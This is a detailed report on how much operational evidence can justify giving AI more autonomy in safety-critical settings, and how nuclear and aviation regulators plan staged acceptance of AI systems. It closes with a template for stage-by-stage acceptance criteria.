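In a self-driving laboratory, AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, requires an incident-free record of "typically hundreds of successful operations" before a system can move from Level 2, where a person continuously watches the AI, to Level 3, where the AI works by itself within strict limits while a person stands by. This record is meant to validate the system's safety claims statistically.

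The formula shows what such a record can support. The last column assumes a laboratory that carries out 50 operations a day.

| Operations without an incident | Incident probability it supports, at 95% confidence | Incidents still possible at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | below 3% | about 10 a week |
| 300 | below 1% | about 3 or 4 a week |
| 900 | below 0.33% | about 1 a week |

The real rate could be much lower, but the record would not show it. "Hundreds" of operations could therefore support SIL 1 or SIL 2, but not SIL 3. This might be acceptable if an incident only spoiled a sample, but the framework's list of past incidents includes chemical reactions that produced more heat than the equipment could remove.

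The mix of operations is also a problem, because a laboratory could pass the test largely by moving liquid between containers. If 5% of the 300 operations involved reactions that give off heat, the record contains only 15 of them. Fifteen operations without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 18%.

*Safe-SDL* combines the operation count with two protections. Separate software checks the AI's commands before the robots carry them out, and an incident automatically returns the system to a lower level until staff have found and corrected the cause. With those protections, a few hundred operations may be a sensible trial period, but they do not validate a strong safety claim. The number should depend on how much harm an incident could do.

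### Why very rare failures defeat testing

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that observing a system in operation could not show that it met the most extreme reliability targets. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software the same year. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls the example of an airliner with a target of one accident in a billion hours. Flying it before certification added almost nothing to any confidence engineers already had.

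Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its makers would need 275 million miles without a fatality. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet can do it much faster, as Waymo's has, but the public is using the cars while the evidence accumulates.

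Critics object that the calculation's assumptions are false because real cars and roads keep changing. Strigini agrees that they are normally false, but defends the calculation as a best case, because if a company's evidence would be too weak even with an unchanging car on unchanging roads, it is certainly too weak in reality.

According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed demanding engineering practices, rather than requiring statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. AI developers cannot easily rely on this approach, because good practice is much weaker evidence that faults are rare in a trained network.

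Adding a safety monitor to a car does not remove the need for road testing. Bishop and colleagues point out that estimating how well a monitor protects a particular vehicle requires considering that vehicle's own errors. A monitor that catches 99% of one AI's mistakes might catch far fewer of another's.

### Using what engineers knew beforehand

The calculations so far use no evidence about the system except its operating record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected to this for road testing, because engineers normally have good reasons to expect a vehicle to be safe before it reaches a public road.

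Bayesian inference can combine those reasons with the record. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then revises the probabilities as results arrive. The starting probabilities, known as the prior, are hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), reduces this difficulty by having assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst result consistent with them.

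Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a simple safety device has no dangerous design faults. If it does have one, they have no opinion about how often it would fail. The device has handled 1,000 demands without failing, and they want to know its chance of handling 5,000 more.

Imagine 1,000 such devices, of which 900 have no faults and 100 do. The worst case turns out to be that each faulty device fails about once in 2,700 demands. If it failed more often, it would probably have revealed itself already. If it failed less often, it would be more likely to get through the next 5,000 demands. At this rate:

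- About 69 of the 100 faulty devices survive the first 1,000 demands, which leaves 969 devices with a clean record.
- About 11 of those 69 also survive the next 5,000.
- So 911 of the 969 devices finish without a failure, or 94%.

The ordinary formula gives a much weaker result. With it, 1,000 demands without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.003, which would allow 15 failures in the next 5,000 demands.

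Most of the extra confidence comes from the prior, however. Bishop and colleagues calculated how confident engineers must be at the start to have 95% confidence in a further period without mishap:

| Future operation, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed that the system has no dangerous faults |
| --- | --- |
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
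| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

For the longest period, the clean record contributes almost nothing. Engineers need about 95% confidence at the start to have 95% at the end.

This is a problem for AI. Bishop and colleagues think a simple safety monitor might plausibly have no dangerous faults, but they don't think this is plausible for the control functions of a self-driving car, which depend heavily on machine learning. Engineers could perhaps defend 90% confidence that the crane's depth limiter has no such faults, but they would struggle to defend the same confidence in a neural network that estimates depth.

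They could make a more modest claim about the network, for example that its failure probability is probably below 0.001. But if they can't justify a stronger claim, the worst-case calculation will never give a better figure than 0.001, even after a billion demands without a failure. They would need other evidence, such as more simulation, to improve it. Since the three nuclear regulators see no way to quantify an AI component's failure probability, a dutyholder would also struggle to justify the initial 0.001 claim.

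For cars, a strong prior reduces the distance required, but it is still long. If engineers were already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than the target, they would need 69 million miles without a fatality instead of 275 million. Few people outside the company would accept such a prior without a lot of evidence.

### Expanding in small steps

Conservative Bayesian inference is more useful for deciding what to do next than for proving that a system will be safe throughout its life. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that past experience supports. A company starts on a small scale, uses its clean record to justify a limited extension, and repeats the calculation as it gains experience.

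In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby interprets aircraft certification as a process in which flight tests need to support confidence for only about the first six months of service, because a new airliner enters service in small numbers. Experience from those months then supports confidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

A growing fleet uses up the horizon quickly. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles complete a two-year pilot without a mishap, and the horizon is five times the past operation. If the fleet stayed at five vehicles, the horizon would last ten years. If the fleet added ten vehicles each month, it would last ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep it above 15 months.

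When a fleet grows at a constant rate, its total operation increases with the square of time. If experience supports a claim about *k* times as much future operation as past operation, the claim therefore covers a calendar period √(*k* + 1) − 1 times as long as the period so far. For *k* = 5, one clean year supports a claim about roughly the next year and a half.

The method works best for machines that do limited jobs in controlled places, such as Bishop and colleagues' example of an autonomous crane in a factory. A single accident removes all the confidence the method provides. They consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something was wrong. A large fleet of road vehicles will eventually have accidents even if it meets its safety target, and the company then needs a different method.

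### Doubt about the claim itself

Engineers can also be badly wrong about a system they have checked very carefully. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much such doubt matters. Let *p* be the confidence that a safety claim is true, *q*ₗ the claimed failure probability, and *q*ₕ the worst failure probability if the claim is false. The risk on the next demand is then at most:

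*p* × *q*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *q*ₕ

Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a risk is one in a billion, but it could otherwise be as high as one in a thousand. In the worst case, the overall risk is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion with the same confidence would make almost no difference.

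Operating without accidents gradually reduces the doubt. If engineers begin with 80% confidence that the probability of failure is one in 100,000, they need 1,000 accident-free demands before they can believe it is even as low as one in 10,000. This is far fewer than the 29,956 demands in the SIL 4 row, but it supports a different kind of claim, a limit on the average risk given the engineers' beliefs. That limit depends on their initial 80% confidence being justified.

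Another way to reduce early risk is to have a second, more modest claim in case the main one is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* that such fall-back claims can tighten the limits on risk during early operation. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), a presentation of the same work, gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have one of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then has a risk of about one in 1,000. If separate evidence showed that the bad models were no worse than one in 10,000, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

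For the silo crane, the conventional limiter could support the second claim. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the AI sends a dangerous command at most once in 100,000 lifts, but fear that, if they are wrong, it might do so once in ten lifts. The risk of a dangerous command is about one in 100 per lift. If an independent limiter stops all but one in 1,000 such commands, the risk that the grab digs too deep falls to about one in 100,000 per lift. At the start of operation, a dutyholder would probably gain more by improving the limiter than by trying to prove that the AI is safer.

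### What carries over to a new version

Dutyholders often have to decide whether an old operating record still counts as evidence after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that people tend to reuse all of the old evidence or none of it. They propose giving the old evidence partial credit, based on how confident an assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old.

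Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and now has to operate there in summer. They assume 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They want to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%.

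Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less evidence, because it cannot show whether summer is no worse. The 90% figure is also a judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by assuming that difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, but they do not calculate the 90% from those percentages, and they leave a more rigorous link to future work.

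They also leave software updates, which are harder, to future work. Safety engineers have long used arguments of the form "at least as safe as before". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) mention two examples in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent". If a new version is no less safe than the old one, counting the old version's record as its own is conservative. But retraining has side effects, so a dutyholder can't just assume that the new version is no less safe.

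Some evidence still applies after retraining. Engineers still know how often dust, poor light and damaged drums occur, and they can still use the limiter's record if the limiter and the demands on it stay the same. The recorded inputs may be more valuable, because engineers can run the new version on them. If the weld site has 2,995 films with reliable answers, it can test each new model on all of them in an afternoon, as long as developers have not trained or adjusted the model on those films.

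This works because the AI's answer about one film does not affect the next film. When an AI drives a crane, each command changes what the camera records next. If the new version chooses differently at the second step, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Engineers then need a simulation, and they have to justify its accuracy too.

### From supervised to independent work

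The same problems arise when the AI receives more autonomy, even if the software doesn't change. A supervised record measures the combined performance of the AI and its supervisor. Suppose a crane completes 2,995 supervised lifts without digging too deep, which supports a failure probability below 0.001. If the operator corrected 95% of the AI's dangerous commands, the AI could have issued a dangerous command in up to 2% of lifts. Without the operator, failures could be 20 times as frequent, so the record that appeared to support SIL 3 would support only SIL 1.

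The dutyholder should therefore count the AI's errors, including those that someone corrected in time. This requires a log of what the AI proposed, what the operator did, and who was right. It can be difficult to establish who was right. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on how they model the vehicle and other road users.

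A company can also let the AI record its decisions while a person does the work. This measures the AI's errors without exposing anyone to them, but only in situations that the person creates. A skilled crane operator, for example, keeps the grab away from awkward positions, whereas an AI working by itself may make a small error, reach a position that rarely occurred in its training, and then make a larger error. Supervisors may also have given the AI the easier jobs.

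How much experience carries over therefore depends on the task. The weld system would receive the same films whether it advised radiographers or made the decisions. If radiographers read every film without seeing the AI's answers, their results could be good evidence of how it would perform alone, except on defects that both missed. The crane's supervised record would be much less informative, because its first unsupervised lifts could involve situations the operator had always avoided.

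## What have regulators said they will accept, and in what order?

Nuclear and aviation regulators broadly agree that they should begin with AI whose failure would do little harm and whose output a person can check, and consider more critical or more autonomous systems once they have some experience. They disagree about how to grade those systems and how much to commit to in advance. The aviation plans have calendar dates, and a draft aviation standard limits how critical a learned component may be, while the nuclear documents have neither.

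Each of these plans covers a whole sector. They set out which applications a regulator expects first, but each operator has to work out for itself what a particular system must achieve before it can take on more responsibility.

### Four boxes for nuclear uses

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort uses of AI by how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how autonomously the AI operates.

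| If the AI fails | A person can check the output before anyone acts on it | The AI acts with little or no human intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The effect on safety or security could be significant | Region 3: for example, tools that help design or maintain safety systems. Outputs need a robust check. | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection. The AI has to work properly, or more robust equipment has to cope when it fails. |
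| There is little or no direct effect | Region 1: companies may have the most flexibility here. | Region 2: someone has to keep the model up to date, and people have less time to step in. |

The main difference between left and right is that, on the right, a person might be able to check the output but not soon enough to prevent harm.

This makes some systems hard to place on the grid. The weld inspection AI in ONR's sandbox seems to belong on the left because it assists radiographers, but it belongs on the right for films that it clears and nobody checks. Whether it goes in the upper or lower row depends on what would happen if a defective weld leaked, and the grid has no threshold for a "significant" effect.

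For evidence, the regulators would start from existing standards. Suppose a company wants AI to help reactor operators make decisions in a control room. No standard covers this, but there are standards for control rooms, safety software and equipment classification. The company would identify which parts apply, list the gaps that AI creates, and find another way to control the risk in each gap. For software tools, the regulators would also want to know whether the tool can introduce or miss a fault, and whether someone can verify its output by other means.

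The regulators give no timetable and do not say how to quantify the risk in each box. If one of the three accepted a use of AI, the others would not have to accept a similar one. They think the consequences of failure in some applications may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify, though better techniques might change this in time.

### Adelard's route map

Adelard developed the grid further in the route map it completed for ONR in March 2026. The route map is a research report, and ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page describes it as the "suggested core elements" of a programme of work. ONR has not adopted it as policy.

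Adelard grades risk in two tables, the first of which uses its four autonomy levels. The risk is low when the AI gives information or advice, medium when it has limited control, and high when it is fully autonomous. These grades are relative, so advice could still be very risky if it misled operators about a critical decision.

The second table combines the consequences of a failure with the chance that anyone would notice it.

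| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors, guards or people would easily detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| The failure would probably go unnoticed for some time | Low | Medium | High |

Detectability is a useful addition because it can reverse the ranking based on autonomy. The AI that drives the silo crane has at least limited control, so the first table grades it medium or higher. The weld inspection AI would be graded low if it only advised radiographers. But a conventional limiter can detect a grab that goes too deep, whereas a defective weld labelled "clear" looks like any other cleared weld. If both failures had the same impact on safety, the second table would usually rank the crane as less risky than the weld inspection, and never as riskier.

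The second table leaves out how often the AI fails, because Adelard thinks the failure rate may be too hard to estimate and could change with retraining. So a system that fails every day can get the same grade as one that fails once in ten years.

Adelard then describes four categories of deployment.

| Category | Example | What the dutyholder would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal safety risk | Software that predicts which parts need maintenance | The AI's failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
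| Safety-related, but the wider system can contain the risk | AI with limited control, hard limits on its outputs, and conventional monitors | The monitors and guards would deal with its failures |
| Safety-related and difficult to contain | A fully autonomous system with a safe state, where a simpler model can veto the main one | The consequences are low enough to tolerate |
| Safety-critical, under tight constraints | Adelard names no application | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |

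An alarm system in the first category performs no safety function, but it can still distract operators if it raises too many false alarms. Adelard also puts language models that help write safety documents in this category, but warns that unchecked errors in AI-generated designs could affect operation.

The fourth category may be nearly empty, because constraints strict enough to make the system acceptable might also remove any advantage over conventional equipment. One constraint Adelard suggests is to forbid full autonomy without effective human supervision.

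Adelard would study all four categories at once but deploy the simpler and less critical systems first. It would also develop and try out its methods on systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. The work has three overlapping phases:

- Phase 1, one to two years: research on regulation, hazard analysis and system design, and on which uses of AI the industry wants.
- Phase 2, one to five years: ONR updates its Safety Assessment Principles, and the first AI systems gain acceptance for low-integrity uses.
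- Phase 3, three to ten years: companies can justify critical systems, such as AI in control rooms, and general-purpose AI tools.

If the timeline starts in March 2026, the first low-integrity systems would be accepted between 2027 and 2031, and control-room systems between 2029 and 2036. Adelard doesn't give calendar years, and says the pace depends on how much the industry wants AI and how fast the research progresses.

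Adelard produced the first version of the route map in 2021. Five years later, it considers the industry to be "still in the early stages of Phase 1", which is meant to last two years at most. One basic task, a survey of what nuclear companies plan to do with AI and when, was still only a recommendation. Adelard also lists possible obstacles, including slow regulatory change, the spread of poor standards, and the difficulty of starting a long-term programme with enough money and staff.

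### EASA's levels and dates

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed timetable. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) has three levels, each divided in two:

- Level 1, assistance: the AI extends what a person can perceive or do (1A), or helps the person choose an action (1B).
- Level 2, human–AI teaming: the person and the AI cooperate (2A) or collaborate more closely (2B).
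- Level 3, advanced automation: the AI decides and acts, and a person can override it (3A) or cannot (3B). A drone that has lost its radio link might need Level 3B.

Every applicant has to describe the AI and assess its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining work depends on both the AI level and the criticality of the application.

EASA's own deadlines are for issuing guidance. The approval dates are industry forecasts, and EASA says the 2035 date is "not a formal target".

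| Milestone | Date in the 2023 roadmap | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | Published in December 2021 |
| Guidance for Level 2 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023, revised version in March 2024 |
| Draft guidance for Level 3 | 2025 | Published on 3 June 2026 |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | First rule proposal in November 2025 |
| Final guidance for Level 3 | 2028 | |
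| First approvals at Level 1 | 2025 (forecast) | No confirmed approval |
| First approvals at Levels 2 and 3A, such as airliners with one pilot | 2035 (forecast) | |
| Autonomous AI, for example in airliners | 2050 or later (forecast) | |

The guidance has kept fairly close to schedule. The Level 3 draft covers operations where the person is remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August and called it the last such paper planned under the 2023 roadmap.

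In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expected formal approvals by the end of 2025. But when EASA (2026) described its work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, and mentioned no approval.

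#### The rule proposals

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should later extend to parts of aviation that the Act does not specifically cover. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

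The first proposal is a general framework. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second, planned for 2026, would connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Manufacturers need both because a general requirement for trustworthy AI has to fit the rules under which they already certify aircraft. EASA's September account covered only the first proposal.

#### What EASA asks for

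Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they see the requirements from the applicant's side.

 

By one account, EASA's guidance papers cover much of the same ground as AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components. Developers also have to explain the model's outputs to engineers and pilots in suitable detail.

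One objective requires applicants to give "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on those its developers used. These limits usually apply only while the mix of inputs stays the same. EASA has funded research into practical ways of producing them.

For now, EASA will accept only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only in components below development assurance levels (DALs) A and B, the two strictest. A manufacturer can't claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

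### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024 and appears not to have replaced it. The roadmap has no autonomy levels. The FAA already has rules and long experience on how pilots and automation share work, and it wants to treat problems in that area as human-factors problems unless AI creates a new risk. It also objects to describing AI in human terms, and holds that AI cannot be a copilot or crew member because that would blur the designer's responsibility. EASA's term "human–AI teaming" is close to the language the FAA wants to avoid.

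The FAA instead separates "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays fixed in service, and its designers have to assess each new version before releasing it. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process. The FAA thinks learning AI might require new regulations, such as rules for continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and gives it a lower priority.

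The FAA would gain experience with learned AI by starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then working up through the DALs. It would also start with experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than on scheduled passenger flights. For a small drone, the FAA says DAL D, the second-lowest level, may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

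AIA, the trade association for American aerospace companies, supports the same order as the regulators, although its members would benefit from a lighter approach. It wants regulators to concentrate first on lower-risk uses and to add new rules only where existing ones have a real gap.

#### A trial at low criticality

Collins Aerospace has tested the approach with a system that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces a calculation that takes much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose it deliberately as a low-risk trial. (One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.)

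Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network's design, operating domain, training data, training process, and test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", a document that settles a new certification question for one project. The agreement establishes what Collins has to show, but it is not evidence that the system has performed safely in service.

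#### Dates and research

In 2024, the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned AI in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. It expected learning AI to remain in early research for more than three years.

It also set dates for some of its own documents: two draft policies by the end of 2024, and papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which would provide more general guidance. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, though the two policies could have appeared and closed for comment before then.

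Research has moved ahead of policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after landing. The team had previously tried their method on a DAL D system, and assumed DAL A this time to test it more severely. The method requires arguments that developers have understood what the system should do, that the system does it, and that anything else it does has no unacceptable effects.

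Paul and colleagues considered two versions of the runway system, one that a pilot can override and one with no human involvement. They labelled these EASA Levels 2 and 3B. Steering off the runway has much the same consequence in both, which is a good reason to keep autonomy separate from criticality. The FAA sponsored the study, but the report states that it is not FAA policy, so a manufacturer could not use it to show that the FAA will accept AI at DAL A.

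Another FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It covers work done between 2021 and 2024, so it may not reflect the latest methods.

### The draft aviation standard

European and American engineers are writing a joint standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. Its name is ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies responsible, describes the limits of the first edition:

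- The model learns from labelled examples and does not change in service.
- The learned component is at DAL C or below, or at the equivalent level for air traffic systems.

Engineers still begin with an ordinary hazard analysis. If it puts the component at DAL A or B, they cannot use the standard. Below that limit, the number of objectives they must meet depends on the effect of a failure. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

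The committee treats a deployed model like other software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A learned model can be correct and still make some errors, because its requirements allow them. For example, a model required to detect 95% of aircraft could miss one in twenty.

The first edition leaves out security and human factors, both of which can undermine an otherwise sound safety case. Separate reports on them are due at the end of 2026. A later edition should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

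The standard is behind schedule. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Worked examples and other supporting material are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without them.

Nuclear suppliers will probably pay more attention to work on functional safety in general. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been drafting a guide on how to show that innovative reactor technology is safe. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and each country can decide whether to adopt the recommendations in the agency's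 safety guides.

Adelard concluded in March 2026 that AI standards were generally not mature enough to provide a solid basis for assessing nuclear systems. It would discourage premature standards and have the industry agree on good practice first. This precaution is reasonable because a poor standard could let companies comply without making their systems safe, but it leaves them without an agreed target in the meantime.

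### The dispute over levels

Adelard does not think discrete levels should describe the "assurance challenge" of an AI system, meaning how hard it is to show that the system is safe. It says the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of AI, including how well people can understand, explain and test it. It adds that research moves quickly, so a problem that looks very hard today may soon become manageable.

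The Collins system illustrates the first reason. Its network and one that looks for other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot could both be Level 1 and DAL D, but the evidence for the camera network is much harder to obtain. The Collins network approximates a known calculation, so engineers can run the original, slower calculation to get the right answer for as many test cases as they like. For the camera network, people have to collect and label images, and nobody can list everything that might appear in the sky.

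The FAA partly recognises this and plans to study three uses of AI separately: fast approximation of equations, recognition of features in an image, and perception of the surrounding workspace. Adelard mentions another way to classify autonomous systems, by whether they react within strict limits, follow rules, or act on general principles in unexpected situations. This classification gives more information about how a system works than the amount of human supervision does.

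EASA's changes to its levels give some support to the second reason. Its first roadmap, in 2020, had three levels. By 2023 each was divided in two, and EASA expected to divide Level 3 again. Its 2026 account adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information with no link to a decision. These changes may improve the scheme, but a company with a ten-year project can't assume that its category will stay the same.

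Aviation still has good reasons to use levels. An FAA advisory committee asked for a roadmap in 2022 because companies did not know what the regulator would accept, and the FAA says this uncertainty makes it harder to bring products to market. A manufacturer that can establish its AI level and DAL early can find out which objectives apply before it spends money on the design. Levels also let EASA publish guidance on AI that assists pilots without first solving the problems of aircraft without pilots.

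A fixed limit also suits an industry in which aircraft, parts and suppliers cross borders. EASA wants authorities to share terminology even where their rules differ, and a fixed limit is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about how well each new model can be understood. Applicants have much more room to dispute whether a network is explainable than whether DAL B is above DAL C.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Adelard uses levels for autonomy, classes for consequences, and grades of low, medium and high for risk. It objects to using levels for the difficulty of the safety argument, but a DAL sets how much rigour a component needs. A component can need relatively little rigour and still be very hard to justify.

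Levels therefore seem much better suited to deciding what standard a system must meet than to predicting whether its developers can meet it. The main danger in aviation's approach is that a company might take a low level to mean the work will be easy. Under Adelard's approach, a company may not know how much evidence is enough until the regulator has examined its particular model. British nuclear companies are used to this uncertainty under goal-setting law, but it makes long-term investment harder to plan.

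### Which conditions can anyone test?

A condition is useful as an acceptance criterion only if people can check whether a system meets it. The roadmaps mix several kinds of statement, which differ in how well they meet this test.

| Entry | Where it appears | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learns offline from labelled examples and stays fixed | EASA guidance; draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Testable now |
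| The learned component is at DAL C or below | EASA guidance; draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Testable after a hazard analysis |
| Someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, or the tool itself is qualified | EASA's 2026 account | Testable, with some judgement about "independently" |
| The developer limits the loss of performance on new inputs | EASA guidance | Testable once there is an agreed figure and method |
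| AI failures do not interfere with safety functions | Adelard, first category | Testable for one design, but with no general test |
| Monitors and guards contain the risk acceptably | Adelard, second category | Needs a threshold |
| Methods exist for highly critical learned AI | FAA, three to five years | Research aim |
| Companies can justify AI in control rooms | Adelard, Phase 3 | Research aim |
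| Airliners fly with one pilot and AI | EASA, around 2035 | Industry forecast |

The first two conditions are the clearest, but they only determine whether an applicant may use a particular route to approval. A badly trained model could satisfy both. The applicant still has to show that the model performs well enough and that the aircraft can tolerate its errors.

The rule on tools could be useful outside aviation. It allows a company to use an AI tool without qualifying it if someone checks all of its output by independent means. That fits the design tools in the nuclear regulators' region 3. But as with the weld films, checking everything could remove most of the savings.

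The nuclear entries are mostly too general to test. Adelard describes what should become possible in each phase, but not what would show that a phase has ended. If ONR accepted a low-integrity AI system, people could agree that Phase 2 had produced a result, but they could not use the route map to decide whether ONR should accept it. Adelard recognises that published AI principles, such as transparency and human oversight, have the same problem. It proposes breaking them down into claims with specified evidence, but this has not yet been done.

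In the meantime, regulators and companies can agree on conditions for one project at a time, as the FAA and Collins did. The FAA plans to use several such agreements to write a more general position on each type of application. This should produce criteria that engineers have tried on real products, but the easiest cases will come first. An agreement about a system that recommends a cruising altitude would be of limited help to a company that wants AI to land the aircraft.

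## How is a roadmap of future acceptance criteria written?

An operator's roadmap divides the future of one AI-enabled system into stages and sets out what the dutyholder would have to show before the system enters each stage. No standard or regulator's guide appears to prescribe such a document, so the dutyholder has to assemble it from existing practice.

The closest template is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which comes from American defence. It proposes that developers write an assurance plan for each system, listing the claims, the evidence each claim needs, who will review it, and how the developers will monitor the system in service. They have to reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever somebody identifies an unanticipated risk. But the framework contains no criteria for any particular system,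 and it leads to one acceptance decision rather than a series of decisions that each give the AI more authority.

ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors introduced in June 2026, says a facility should have an adequate safety case before each stage of its life begins, such as construction or operation. For complex projects, it also suggests a strategy document, which can cover the schedule, assumptions and remaining uncertainties. But these stages follow the life of the facility, and an AI component could gain a lot of authority within one of them.

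*Safe-SDL*, the framework for self-driving laboratories, has six levels of autonomy and rules for moving up and down between them. Its main criterion for moving up is a rough number of operations without an incident. A dutyholder could combine the three approaches by using Kapusta and colleagues' plan, ONR's requirement for a complete safety case at every stage, and *Safe-SDL*'s rules for moving between stages.

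### What each stage should specify

| Field | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function and authority | What the AI decides or does, and what it may not do | The AI gradually takes on work that nobody decided to give it |
| Integrity claimed | How dependable the safety case needs the AI to be, even if the answer is "no claim" | Other engineers count on protection that nobody has justified |
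| Operating domain | The equipment, materials and conditions covered | Good results in easy conditions become permission to work in hard ones |
| Controls in place | Monitors, guards and human checks | Nobody can tell whether a good record is due to the AI or to the controls |
| Evidence required | Number of cases, pass mark, confidence and source of the data | People decide how much is enough after they have seen the results |
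| Decision and review | Who decides, and who reviews the evidence independently | The project team approves its own progress |
| Controls that may be relaxed | The particular checks that may stop or shrink on entry to the stage | Staff drop several checks at once, or keep useless ones for years |
| Reversion conditions | The results or events that send the system back, and to which stage | After a bad result, people argue about whether it was bad enough |
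| Assumptions | Facts that must stay true, each with a person responsible for it | A change elsewhere on the site undermines the evidence and nobody notices |
| Review date | The date on which the criteria lapse unless somebody renews them | Old criteria survive the discovery of new hazards or better tests |
| Status | Accepted, provisional, or no known method | Readers mistake a research aim for a plan |

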